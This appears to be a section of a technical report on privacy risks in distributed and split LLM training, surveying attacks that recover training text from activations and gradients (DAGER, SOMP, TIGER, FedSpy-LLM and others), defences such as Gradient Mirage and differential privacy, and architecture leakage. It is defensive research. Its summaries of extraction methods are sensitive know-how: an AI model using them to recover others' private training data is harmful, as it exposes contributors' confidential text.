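Adding random noise to activations is a poor defence for finished models. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), stronger noise lowered the attacker's accuracy slightly while severely damaging the model's output. Rounding activations to eight bits left the attack highly accurate. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) also found, on two small models, that enough noise to protect the text makes the model useless.

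These results may not hold for training, because a model that trains with noise from the start could learn to tolerate more of it. They do show that activations contain a lot of redundancy. An attacker needs only enough information to pick one token from a list, while the later layers need finer detail to predict the next token.

Compression, which pipelines need anyway, has a similar weakness as a way to hide the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* includes compressors that reduce GPT-2's 768 numbers per token to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compressor still recovered an average of 19% to 69% of tokens, depending on the layer.

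Politis and Pappas also tried blending each activation with a secret decoy from an earlier batch. The attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and 48% to 66% of names in full, but recovered at most 1.5% of the 32-token passages without an error. Blending also substantially worsened the model, raising its perplexity by 27% to 32%.

### What the returned gradient adds

When the run owner keeps the last layers, the contributor before them receives a gradient that depends on the targets. Consider the simplest case, in which only the final multiplication stays at home. Let h be the activation at one position, e_v the output vector for vocabulary entry v, p_v the probability the model gives to that entry, and y the correct token. The gradient that comes back is

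∂L/∂h = Σ p_v e_v − e_y

The correct token's vector appears in the gradient with a minus sign, so reversing the gradient gives a vector that points towards it. For example, if the model gives "recovered" a probability of 10% after "the patient", the reversed gradient contains 90% of the vector for "recovered", minus small amounts of the vectors for other words. An attacker who knows the output vectors can find the one that best matches the reversed gradient. Extra layers at home make this relationship less clear but don't remove it.

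*LLM-Attack Suite* measures how much the returned gradient helps an attacker recover training text. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2, froze them, and attacked the boundary after the sixth of their twelve layers. The attacker had the public version of the early layers. When it had only activations, it proposed 32 candidate tokens for each position, ran them through those layers, and kept the ones that best reproduced the recorded activations. When it also had gradients, it took half the candidates from the activations and half from the reversed gradient at the previous position.

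Token recovery rose from 94.2% to 97.4%, and the share of passages recovered without any error rose from 13.7% to 37.8%. The second gain is much larger because all 32 tokens in a passage must be correct. If errors were independent, 94.2% accuracy would give 0.942³² ≈ 15% perfect passages and 97.4% would give about 43%, fairly close to the measured shares. When Politis and Pappas shuffled the gradients between passages, token recovery fell back to 93.9%, so the improvement came from the gradient. Adding moderate noise to the gradient or rounding it to eight bits made almost no difference.

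This attacker also depended on public layers, and a gradient-only attack recovered just 50% of tokens. For a contributor in the middle of a pipeline, activations reveal more than gradients, but gradients add some information that activations miss.

### How zero gradients exposed the decoys

A gradient can also undo a defence that works on activations. The system in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training* splits the work between a trusted computer, which keeps the data and the end layers, and an untrusted one in the cloud. The trusted computer sends activations in frames of 80 rows, with 32 from real training text and 48 decoys from other text. It also compresses each row to 64 numbers, adds noise, and rotates and shuffles the contents with a new secret key for every request.

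The system passed its original evaluation, which tested the defence only on activations. A decoder that beat simple guessing by 24 percentage points on unprotected activations beat it by only 0.3 points on protected ones.

But the trusted computer left the decoys out when it calculated the loss. Changing a decoy could not change the loss, so each decoy's gradient was exactly zero, and the trusted computer sent those zeros back to the cloud. The cloud could pick out the real rows by excluding the rows of zeros. This worked for all 4,096 frames in each of nine runs with different random seeds, and it required no training or knowledge of the secret keys.

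One layer of protection failed completely, exposing which rows were real, but the others still hid nearly all the text. An attack on the contents of those rows recovered only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points more tokens than always guessing the most common one, which is right about 5% to 6% of the time. It recovered no rare tokens, and the experiments provide no evidence that the cloud could reconstruct sentences.

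The repair clipped each row of the returned gradient to a small maximum size and added random noise, so that the decoys' rows were no longer zero. In three runs with the repair, the cloud could not identify the real rows in any of the 1,024 frames per run. The repair increased the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which makes perplexity about 1% higher.

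The small penalty for the repairs applies only to the leaks that Politis and Pappas measured. They did not test attacks that combine observations from many training steps, exploit what the cloud has stored, use timing, examine the cloud's responses, or try to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. They also did not adapt the standard gradient attacks that reconstruct whole sequences. The repaired runs lasted only 2,000 steps, on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

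The system also outsourced very little. The cloud trained a stand-in for the real middle layers, with between about 100 and 161 trainable parameters, because ordinary layers cannot work on scrambled activations. The main configuration still raised the loss by about 0.9 nats, well over its limit of 0.35. A smaller configuration, in which the stand-in replaced four layers instead of eleven, stayed within the limit. Neither result shows whether a contributor could train billions of weights on activations disguised this heavily.

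The follow-up work makes that look difficult. In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) searched 19 other configurations and found none that passed every test. Thirteen leaked too much, and the other six damaged the model or failed to show that the cloud's work improved it. Seven redesigned defences also leaked features of the text. In the tests that passed their own checks, a decoder could estimate how much punctuation a passage contained, with a correlation 0.79 to 0.89 above the control. The permitted limit was 0.02. The amount of punctuation could help a contributor distinguish code from prose, though it would not reveal the text itself.

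### Gradient Mirage

Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Mirage*, deal with a more direct attack on the returned gradient. They studied U-shaped split learning, in which a curious server holds the middle layers. The server knows the activation x that it sent to the client's last layers, and it receives the gradient g that comes back. It then looks for the targets that would explain that gradient:

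ỹ* = argmin D(g, ∇ₓL(F(x), ỹ))

F is a copy of the client's last layers, ỹ is a guess at the targets, L is the loss and D measures the difference between two gradients. The server starts with random guesses and adjusts them until the calculated gradient matches the real one. It doesn't have the client's current weights, so it uses the public weights from before fine-tuning. Each text in a batch has its own rows in the gradient, so the server can solve for each text separately.

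Keeping the targets local is not enough to keep them secret. Without a defence, the attack recovered the text almost perfectly, even though the client also kept the model's last five layers local. ROUGE-L was between 0.98 and 1.00 across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three datasets of code, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Setting most of the gradient's entries to zero hardly helped, with ROUGE-L still between 0.79 and 1.00.

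Gradient Mirage alters the gradient that the client sends so that the server can't find any text that would produce it. The client computes two losses. The first covers every token and trains the client's last layers, and its gradient never leaves the client. The second covers only some tokens, about 60% in the main experiments, and produces the gradient for the server. Before sending that gradient, the client multiplies each token's contribution by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000 and randomly tilts the direction of the result. When the server passes a gradient back to the client's first layers, the client divides it by 1,750, the average multiplier, to restore its normal size.

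The server can still train on this gradient because it points in roughly the right direction. But no set of targets would produce it under the ordinary loss, so the search finds wrong answers. ROUGE-L fell to between 0.03 and 0.45 across all models and datasets and both noise levels. An attacker who also tried to estimate the multiplier did no better.

The effect on the model varied widely. The next table gives results for the code dataset at the stronger noise level. Its last column shows the perplexity when the client trains only its own last layers, which doesn't require it to send gradients to the server.

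| Model | ROUGE-L, undefended | ROUGE-L, defended | Perplexity, undefended | Perplexity, defended | Perplexity, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

On Llama-3-8B, the defence barely reduced performance. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it removed most of the benefit of sending gradients, reducing split training's perplexity improvement over training the last layers alone from 1.06 to 0.14.

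The results are also hard to extend to pretraining. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, with weaker noise, Miao and colleagues froze the server's layers, and perplexity rose by only 0.6% to 1.4%. The outsourced layers had already learned nearly everything they needed before fine-tuning began, so distorting their gradients did little harm. In a run from scratch, those layers would start with random weights and have to learn from the distorted gradients alone. But the attacker would also no longer have a public copy of the last layers. Neither the attack nor the defence has been tested under those conditions.

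If Gradient Mirage's partial loss skips the last few tokens of a text, their gradients are also exactly zero, and the server can tell that the client is hiding something. Miao and colleagues avoid this by always including the last five tokens in the loss. The server may also see the same text again on later passes, with different tokens skipped each time. The published attacks work on one step at a time and don't combine what the server sees across passes.

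The defence's largest gap is that it covers only the returned gradient. The server still receives activations from the client's first six layers, the kind of signal that Dai and colleagues inverted. A run owner would need a second defence for those activations, and it would have to work alongside the first. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one called PrivPair, which reduced the success of three attacks to nearly zero on conversations about mental health and short customer queries. PrivPair was least effective against BiSR, which uses activations and gradients together, as a contributor in the middle of a pipeline could.

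## Recovering training text from shared weight updates

In data parallelism, a contributor reads the text assigned to it and also downloads updates that other contributors computed from text it may never have received. The contributor can use gradient inversion to try to reconstruct that text from the updates.

### Why every peer can attack the others

Most research on gradient inversion comes from federated learning, where clients send updates to a central server. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which knows the model's current weights and sees each client's update separately. In an open data-parallel run, every peer has the same view. In the system that Lidin and colleagues built for Gauntlet's first run, each peer stores its updates in its own cloud bucket and posts the bucket's read keys on the blockchain, because the other peers need the updates to compute the average.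 The survey *LLM Security* (2025) warns that any node can steal its neighbours' data in a network that exchanges gradients freely.

Gradient inversion would have gained an attacker nothing on Covenant-72B, because the training text was public and peers could download whole shards. It matters more when participants train on their own private data, or when a server limits each contributor to its assigned text. In the second case, an operator with 5% of the slots should see only 5% of the text, but it could see nearly all of it if the text could be recovered from the shared updates.

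Pipeline contributors have less information from which to recover training text. Machines that hold the same stage share updates, but a middle stage takes activations as input. An attacker who recovered those activations would still have to turn them into text without the earlier layers. The published attacks described here assume that the attacker has the full model.

### How a gradient contains its inputs

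A linear layer multiplies each token's input vector x by a weight matrix W to produce y = xW. The backward pass then gives each token an error signal e, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient for the weights is a sum over tokens:

∂L/∂W = Σ xₜᵀeₜ

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of x multiplied by every entry of e. Suppose a batch has one token, with x = (2, 1, 3) and e = (0.5, −1). The gradient's two columns are (1, 0.5, 1.5) and (−2, −1, −3). Both are multiples of x, so an attacker who doesn't know e can still learn the input's direction and look for the vocabulary entry that matches it.

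A second token, with x = (0, 1, 1) and e = (1, 2), changes the columns to (1, 1.5, 2.5) and (−2, 1, −1). Neither column now matches an input, but both lie in the plane that contains the two inputs. Most other vocabulary vectors lie outside that plane, so the attacker can test each vocabulary entry by measuring its distance from the plane, which is zero for the tokens in the batch.

With more tokens, the plane grows into a subspace with at most one dimension per token. Once there are as many independent inputs as the model's width, the subspace fills the space and every vocabulary entry passes the test. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, and a peer processed 393,216 tokens per step, 48 times as many. Repeated tokens add no new directions in the first layer, but that much web text almost certainly contains more than 8,192 different tokens.

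The embedding table can leak text more directly. It has one row per vocabulary entry, and the model looks up only the rows for tokens in the text. If a batch contained only "the patient recovered", only three rows would have a nonzero gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) explains that the nonzero rows therefore reveal which tokens were in the batch, though not their order. People fine-tuning a finished model can prevent this by freezing its embeddings, but that is much less practical when training from scratch, because the embeddings start out random and need training.

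Covenant-72B used the same table for its input embeddings and its output vectors, an arrangement called tying. On the output side, the gradient for vocabulary entry v is

Σ (pₜ,ᵥ − yₜ,ᵥ) hₜ

where hₜ is the final activation at position t, pₜ,ᵥ is the probability the model gives to v, and yₜ,ᵥ is 1 if v is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Every entry has some probability, so every row receives some gradient and the telltale zeros disappear. The correct tokens still stand out. If the model gives "recovered" a probability of 10% where it is correct, that row's multiplier is −0.9, while a word with a one-in-a-million chance has a multiplier of 0.000001. AdamW blurs the difference further, because it scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient can still produce a normal-sized step.

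### From Deep Leakage from Gradients to DAGER

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) introduced gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts a made-up input until its gradient matches the real one. This works well for images, because pixel values can change gradually, but is harder to apply to text, which consists of separate tokens. LAMP (2022) added a language model to steer the search towards plausible sentences, and alternated between adjusting the tokens and reordering them. FILM (2022) read the tokens from the embedding gradient and used a language model to put them in order. DAGER (2024) replaced the search with the subspace test, which can recover small batches exactly. Gradient Mirage defends against a variant of gradient matching.

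*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared these attacks with its own on BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. The private text was short English sentences from the CoLA collection.

| Attack | ROUGE-L, one sentence | ROUGE-L, eight sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| LAMP | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| FILM | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| DAGER | 0.99 | 0.44 |
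| FedSpy-LLM | 0.93 | 0.65 |

DAGER does much better on models like GPT-2, in which each position depends only on earlier ones, because it can recover a sequence one token at a time.

Many early tests also made the attacker's job easier. According to Feng and colleagues, these tests often gave the attacker the exact sequence lengths and turned off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Feng and colleagues' attack, GRAB, estimates both the text and which parts dropout disabled. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training text in standard tests and also worked with dropout on and the embeddings frozen.

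### Attacks on larger batches

FedSpy-LLM combines gradient matching with the subspace test. It adjusts made-up token vectors until their gradient resembles the real one, penalizing vectors outside the subspace. It then builds each sentence by trying the recovered tokens in each position and keeping the one whose gradient fits best. For batches of four CoLA sentences on GPT-2, this ordering step raised ROUGE-L from 0.25 to 0.90 without changing which words the attack found.

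Larger batches weakened the attack considerably. With 128 CoLA sentences on GPT-2, it scored 0.33 on ROUGE-1, which counts recovered words regardless of order, and 0.16 on ROUGE-L. With 128 clinical notes, the scores were 0.20 and 0.03, so the attacker recovered some of the words but almost none of their order.

Larger models leaked more text. With 64 CoLA sentences, ROUGE-1 was 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the size of Covenant-72B. Meerza and colleagues suggest that larger models' gradients make the subspace penalty more effective. Greater width probably also helps the attack, because a wider model can process more tokens before they fill the space.

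*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extended the attack to many long texts at once. It first scores every vocabulary entry against the gradients of separate attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and keeps at most a few thousand tokens. It then assembles those tokens into candidate sentences, favouring ones that read fluently. Finally, it calculates the gradient that each candidate would produce and chooses a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. Few combinations fit, because each gradient contains very many numbers.

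SOMP's main tests used GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. For 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each on GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 0.76 and DAGER 0.32. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, but their appendix labels identical figures for smaller batches ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words. They also report that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, but they show those scores only in a plot. A batch that size could hold 65,536 tokens, far more than GPT-J-6B's width of 4,096. SOMP probably gets past the width limit because its last stage compares whole sentences instead of testing tokens one by one. Removing that stage caused the largest drop in its scores.

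The attack also takes little compute. Recovering a batch of 16 long reviews from GPT-2 took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) designed the *TIGER* attack to work with imprecise gradients. DAGER accepts or rejects each token by a strict distance threshold, so small errors can make it reject every correct token. TIGER instead gradually adjusts a token's vector to bring its activations close to the gradient subspaces of the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest vocabulary entry. When Kalikman and colleagues stored gradients from Gemma-3-4B in a common 16-bit format, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, while DAGER's fell to zero.

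However, TIGER was tested on small batches. The main test on Gemma-3-4B used at most eight passages of 16 tokens, and the attacker knew the weights, the number of passages and their lengths. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens as the number of tokens approaches the model's width.

Contributors can also share much smaller updates by training only a few added weights, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA, but these updates can still reveal training text. *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructs text from LoRA updates to BERT and a similar model, with less success on longer sequences. In Meerza and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 with four sentences, a version of LoRA reduced the reconstructed text's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the original, from 0.94 to 0.62.

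### How far the tests are from an internet run

| | Model | Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | What the attacker sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSpy-LLM | Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | Short sentences | One exact gradient | ROUGE-1 0.69 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | 128 | Short sentences | One exact gradient | ROUGE-L 0.16 |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | 16 | Up to 512 | One exact gradient | ROUGE-L 0.76 |
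| SOMP | GPT-J-6B, Qwen3-8B | 128 | Up to 512 | One exact gradient | Some meaningful text |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 16 | One exact gradient | ROUGE-L 0.92 |
| Covenant-72B update | Covenant-72B | 5,760 | 2,048 | 30 steps combined, 1.6% of values sent, 2 bits each | Apparently untested |

A Covenant-72B update covers 45 times as many sequences as SOMP's largest batch and at least 180 times as many tokens. It also combines 30 training steps, each starting from slightly different weights. AdamW makes those steps harder to separate because each one depends on running averages that the peer never shares.

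Taking several steps before sharing does not guarantee protection. *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (2026) proves that an observer can calculate every participant's gradient at every step in one method where participants take a single unshared step between messages. Each message in that method contains two vectors, which gives the observer enough equations to solve for the unshared step. The same calculation would not work on Covenant-72B, where a peer sends one compressed summary of 30 steps.

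Li and Li also tested SOMP on updates that combined many training steps. Their clients fine-tuned GPT-2 on short film reviews and shared only the total change in the weights. After 20 passes over the local data, SOMP still scored 0.96 on ROUGE-1. The repeated passes gave each review many chances to influence the update, whereas a Covenant-72B peer normally used each sequence once in a round. The test is closer to the situation of a participant who trains repeatedly on a small private dataset, who has more reason than a Covenant-72B peer to worry about text being recovered.

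Covenant-72B peers compressed their updates by keeping only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096 and rounding them to 2 bits. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024) argues that this kind of compression hinders gradient inversion because it loses information and changes the gradient's direction. But *CENSOR* (2025) notes that existing attacks have sometimes succeeded against gradients with most values removed. Removing most of the returned gradient also did little to stop the attack on split learning that Miao and colleagues studied.

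The compressed update is still much larger than the text used to compute it. It keeps one value in 64 from a 72-billion-weight model, or about 1.1 billion values. Each takes 14 bits, 12 for its position in the block and 2 for its size, for a total of about 2 gigabytes. The 11.8 million tokens used to compute the update take up 47 megabytes. The update is therefore large enough to contain the text, though an attacker may not be able to extract it.

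Later updates also include some of the detail left out of earlier ones. Covenant-72B used error feedback, in which a peer saves whatever it did not send, multiplies it by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's update. An attacker who records every round might be able to combine these delayed pieces, although each would be mixed with information from newer text.

No published experiment appears to have tried to recover text from updates that combine many steps and are compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's. Li and Li warn that compression could make SOMP discard the right tokens in its first stage, and Kalikman and colleagues leave compression to future work. Recovering ordinary documents from a Covenant-72B update would probably be very difficult with current methods, but a run owner has no proof that it is impossible.

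### What an update reveals without exact text

An attack can recover many tokens without recovering a readable document. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) recommends measuring both token recovery and readability. Even scattered words from a secret dataset may matter if they include a patient's name or the title of an unannounced product.

An attacker who already has a text can ask an easier question, which is whether the run trained on it. This is called membership inference. Gauntlet's validator does something similar when it compares a peer's LossScore on assigned and random data. Each comparison changes a running score:

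μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps less, and γ sets how slowly the score changes. Suppose an honest peer's update helps more on the assigned data in 60% of comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, its average sign would be about 0.2. A peer that ignored its assignment would average near zero, usually between −0.2 and 0.2. The validator can therefore get a useful signal from enough comparisons, even if each one is weak evidence.

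Lidin and colleagues used this comparison in Covenant-72B, where peers took 30 local steps per update and heavily compressed the result. The run's system for checking peers relied on these compressed updates retaining some information about the data used to compute them. Any peer with candidate text could make the same comparison, because it had the model and could download the updates.

The validator, however, tests a peer's assigned data as a group, and a single document among 5,760 sequences would have a much smaller effect. An attacker would also need a good control, because training on one medical article reduces the loss on others. Gauntlet's control is random text from the same dataset as the assigned text. An outsider would have to find text of the same kind that the run had definitely not used.

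Broad topics should be easier to detect than individual documents, because many documents on the same topic push the weights in similar directions, and averaging their updates does not hide the topic. An attacker could measure how much an update improves the model's performance on samples of medical notes, court judgments and computer code, and infer what kind of text the peer trained on.

### Secure aggregation

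Secure aggregation lets a group calculate the sum of its updates without revealing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of peers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two peers have updates of 3 and 5 and share the number 100, they send 103 and −95. The sum is still 8, but neither message reveals its sender's update.

The random numbers cancel exactly, so the method doesn't have to reduce the model's quality. It does require extra communication and a way to handle peers that disconnect before their numbers cancel. These requirements would be demanding in a run like Covenant-72B. Each peer sent a different 1.6% of its values, but the random numbers would have to cover every position that any peer might use, which would undo most of the compression. The method would also hide the individual updates that Gauntlet scores, so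 the owner would need another way to detect cheating.

Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the updates could leak training text. Covenant-72B combined an average of 16.9 updates per round, covering about 97,000 sequences, which would make text recovery harder. But a Sybil operator who controlled all but one of the peers could subtract their own updates from the sum and expose the remaining peer's update. Meerza and colleagues exclude secure aggregation from their threat model, and Kalikman and colleagues did not test it.

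### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect what an observer sees. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With small ε and δ, an observer can hardly tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The standard training method with this guarantee shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, and tracks the total privacy loss across all training steps.

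The noise makes training harder because it affects every weight. Suppose C is 1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the model has 72 billion weights. The noise vector then has a length of √72,000,000,000, or about 268,000, while one sequence's gradient has a length of at most 1. After averaging over 192 sequences, the noise is still about 1,400 times longer than the longest possible average gradient. The two would be equally long only with about 268,000 sequences. Random noise partly cancels over many steps, so training can tolerate a lot of it, but private training generally needs very large batches. Covenant-72B's compression would add another problem, because a peer that sends only its largest values would send mostly noise.

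Secure aggregation can let each peer add less noise, because observers see only the sum of the updates, which includes the noise from all the peers. With 17 peers, each can add about a quarter as much noise as it would need if observers could see its update on its own.

The available measurements of how much adding noise and limiting gradients reduce model quality come from fine-tuning, and the results conflict. Meerza and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and found that accuracy fell substantially with noise above 0.00001 or a gradient limit tighter than 0.3. At those settings, their attack still achieved a ROUGE-L of 0.42, compared with 0.60 without protection. The noise was thousands of times smaller than the gradient limit, whereas a meaningful formal privacy guarantee usually requires the two to be similar in size.

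In Kalikman and colleagues' test, Gemma-3-4B tolerated about a thousand times more noise. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed until the noise level exceeded 0.01. At a noise level of 1, accuracy fell towards that of random guessing. Noise levels are hard to compare between experiments because gradient size depends on the model and task.

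TIGER's recovery of eight passages had already fallen to a ROUGE-L of 0.18 with noise of 0.001, the highest level tested, so noise between 0.001 and 0.01 might block most of this attack without much loss of accuracy, at least when fine-tuning on batches of that size. That would help against a known attack, but it would not be differential privacy, because the experiment did not limit each example's gradient or track the total privacy loss. Neither experiment measures how much a formal guarantee would reduce accuracy when training a large model from scratch.

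Compression can provide a formal privacy guarantee if its designer adds the right kind of randomness. *Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy* (2026) modifies a compressor to achieve ε = 0 and δ = 1 − q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. The modification also multiplies the parameters that determine how well training converges by 1 − q, so setting δ = 0.01 cuts them to 1% of their original values. Strong privacy could therefore make training very slow. Covenant-72B's compressor did not have this modification.

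Even a strong differential privacy guarantee covers only individual examples. If a company trains on a million medical notes, differential privacy can hide whether a particular note was among them, but an observer could still learn that the company was training on medical notes.

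## What client code, tensor shapes and traffic reveal about the architecture

Secure aggregation and differential privacy can protect training text, but they don't hide the model's architecture, because a machine can't run a layer without instructions for computing it. Data-parallel contributors learn the whole architecture because they hold the complete model. An owner who wants to hide any of it has to divide the model into stages, and each contributor still learns nearly everything about its own stage.

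### What a machine needs to run its layers

Most large language models repeat one basic layer, which has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It then weights each earlier token's value by how closely that token's key matches the current token's query. Several heads do this in parallel, each using its own section of those lists. The feed-forward part then expands the list of numbers that represents each token, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the list again. Normalization steps rescale the activations to keep them in a stable range.

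The table lists the information a machine needs to run such layers. The values for Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues and from the released settings in Hugging Face's *Covenant-72B / config.json*.

| What the machine needs | Covenant-72B | Do the shapes of the weights show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 8,192 | Yes |
| Width of keys and values | 1,024 | Yes |
| Feed-forward width | 28,672 | Yes |
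| Expert routing | None | Yes, if the layer has a router |
| Number of heads | 64 for queries, 8 for keys and values | Only the ratio |
| Attention pattern | Earlier tokens only, within 2,048 | No |
| Position encoding | Rotary, with a base of 500,000 | No |
| Nonlinear function | SiLU | No |
| Normalization | RMSNorm, with a constant of 0.00001 | Only that it has weights |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit in the released file | No, but the storage format does |
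| Starting weights | Random, with a spread of 0.02 | No |

Covenant-72B's query matrix is 8,192 × 8,192, and its key and value matrices are each 8,192 × 1,024. Since 8,192 ÷ 1,024 = 8, eight query heads share each key-value head. These shapes don't determine the number of heads, because 64 query heads and eight key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide, would give the same shapes as 128 query heads and 16 key-value heads, each 64 wide. A contributor can find the number of heads in the code, which has to split the queries, keys and values into heads.

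Tensor sizes can also reveal mistakes in a published description. Each Covenant-72B layer has 134.2 million weights in its query and output matrices, 16.8 million in its key and value matrices, 704.6 million in its three feed-forward matrices and 16,384 in its normalization steps. The 80 layers together have 68,452,352,000 weights. Lidin and colleagues describe one table of 262,208 entries that serves as both input embeddings and output vectors, which would bring the total to about 70.6 billion. But they report 72,747,327,488 weights, which is exactly the total for the 80 layers, two separate tables of 262,144 entries, as in the released settings, and a final normalization step with 8,192 weights.

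Covenant-72B therefore almost certainly had separate input and output tables. This makes gradient inversion somewhat easier than the published description implies, because the input table's raw gradient still contains the telltale zeros.

Models with identical shapes can compute different things. Hugging Face's *Covenant-72B-Chat / config.json* describes a version fine-tuned for conversation, whose matrices have the same dimensions as the base model's. But its rotary base, which affects how attention encodes the distance between tokens, is 10,000 instead of 500,000, and its normalization constant is ten times smaller. Both values are the software library's defaults, so the file may contain an error. Someone who saw only the shapes couldn't tell which values were right, but a contributor's machine needs the right ones to do useful work.

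Tensor shapes also don't show the order of operations. Snewin describes how Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter model recovered slowly from sudden jumps in the loss when the team used a design based on Llama. Normalizing the queries and keys and reordering the other normalization steps solved the problem. But the new order broke the compression that the pipeline relied on, until the team froze the normalization weights at a single constant. A contributor could read the final arrangement in the client code, but couldn't learn from the code alone why the team chose it or what had failed before.

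In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router's matrix has one column per expert, so its shape shows the number of experts. The code shows how many experts process each token and how the router spreads tokens across the experts.

A contributor who joins late may never see the initial weights. In the system that Avraham and colleagues describe, only the first machine in a new stage keeps its random starting weights, and later arrivals load trained ones. A late contributor could still learn the initialization method if the client code includes it. Each machine also runs its own optimizer, so the client contains learning rates as well as layer designs.

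### What workers and trainers know

In Pluralis-8B, the trainers had more information about the model's layout than did the workers, the machines that held its weights. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes the newer design, with direct routing and no trainers.

| | Worker in Pluralis-8B | Trainer in Pluralis-8B | Worker in the newer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights it holds | One stage | None | One stage |
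| What it knows about the pipeline | Its own stage | Every stage and the machines available there | Its own stage and the machines in the next one |
| Activations it handles | At its own stage's boundaries | At every boundary, in compressed form | At its own stage's boundaries |

These limits apply to the information available to each program while it runs. The person who owns the machine may learn more, because Avraham and colleagues distribute the worker and trainer roles in the same software package. Their system also assigns each newcomer to whichever stage needs help, so the client presumably includes what it needs to run any stage open to contributors. To hide one stage's design from contributors at another, a model owner would have to give each stage a separate client with only its own layers.

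Coordination records can also reveal a worker's place in the model. In the newer design, workers announce themselves under names such as "head.0.0", "body1.0.1" and "tail.0.0", and each one looks up machines in the next stage. In a 13-stage example from Pluralis, the head and each of the 11 body stages have four layers and the tail has two. A contributor running a worker in the last body stage would know that the stage was number 11 and that its activations went to the tail. If they assumed that every stage had four layers like their own, they would estimate a depth of 52 layers instead of the actual 50. Random stage names would make such inferences harder with almost no overhead.

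### Inferring the rest of the model from one stage

If every layer has the same design, a contributor who sees one layer knows the design of nearly the whole model. In Covenant-72B, the 80 repeated layers contain about 94% of the weights, and almost all the rest are in the embedding and output tables. If the run had used a pipeline, a contributor with four layers could have described the design of the other 76 without seeing them, but would still have needed to find out how many there were.

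The client's settings may reveal how many stages the model is split into. In Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter run, each stage capped the size of its gradients at 1/√S, where S is the number of stages. A contributor who found a cap of 0.25 could calculate that S = 16, then multiply by the number of layers in their own stage to estimate the model's depth.

Timing gives a rougher clue to the number of stages. Avraham and colleagues note that the number of network trips per piece of text grows in proportion to the number of stages. A contributor could time how long each piece takes to return for its backward pass and estimate how many stages come after the contributor's own. Slow machines and busy connections would distort any single measurement, but the contributor can average many of them.

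The extrapolation fails when layers differ. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the first three of 61 layers use ordinary feed-forward blocks and the rest use experts. A contributor in the middle would see only layers with experts and would probably guess wrong about the first three. An owner could also place an unusual layer in a stage it runs itself, and contributors would have no direct evidence of it.

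A middle stage also doesn't contain the embedding or output tables, so its contributor can't easily learn the vocabulary size unless they receive token IDs or a copy of the embeddings. Pluralis-8B's middle stages probably did have this information.

A Sybil operator can fill many of these gaps by joining several stages. Unextractable Protocol Models don't prevent this, because their transforms don't change each stage's design and the operator needs to join each stage only once, briefly.

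### What message sizes reveal to an outsider

Even when activations are encrypted, an internet provider can see the size of each message. Without compression, that size is

positions × width × bytes per number

In Snewin's example, a message carrying the activations for a sequence of about 4,096 tokens, at four bytes per number, takes up 67 megabytes. Dividing that size by 4,096 tokens and by four bytes gives a width of about 4,096.

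The outsider has to know or guess the other two quantities. The same message could contain 8,192 positions at a width of 2,048, or two-byte numbers at a width of 8,192. In Pluralis-8B, trainers sent one sequence at a time, so the outsider wouldn't also have to guess the number of sequences per message.

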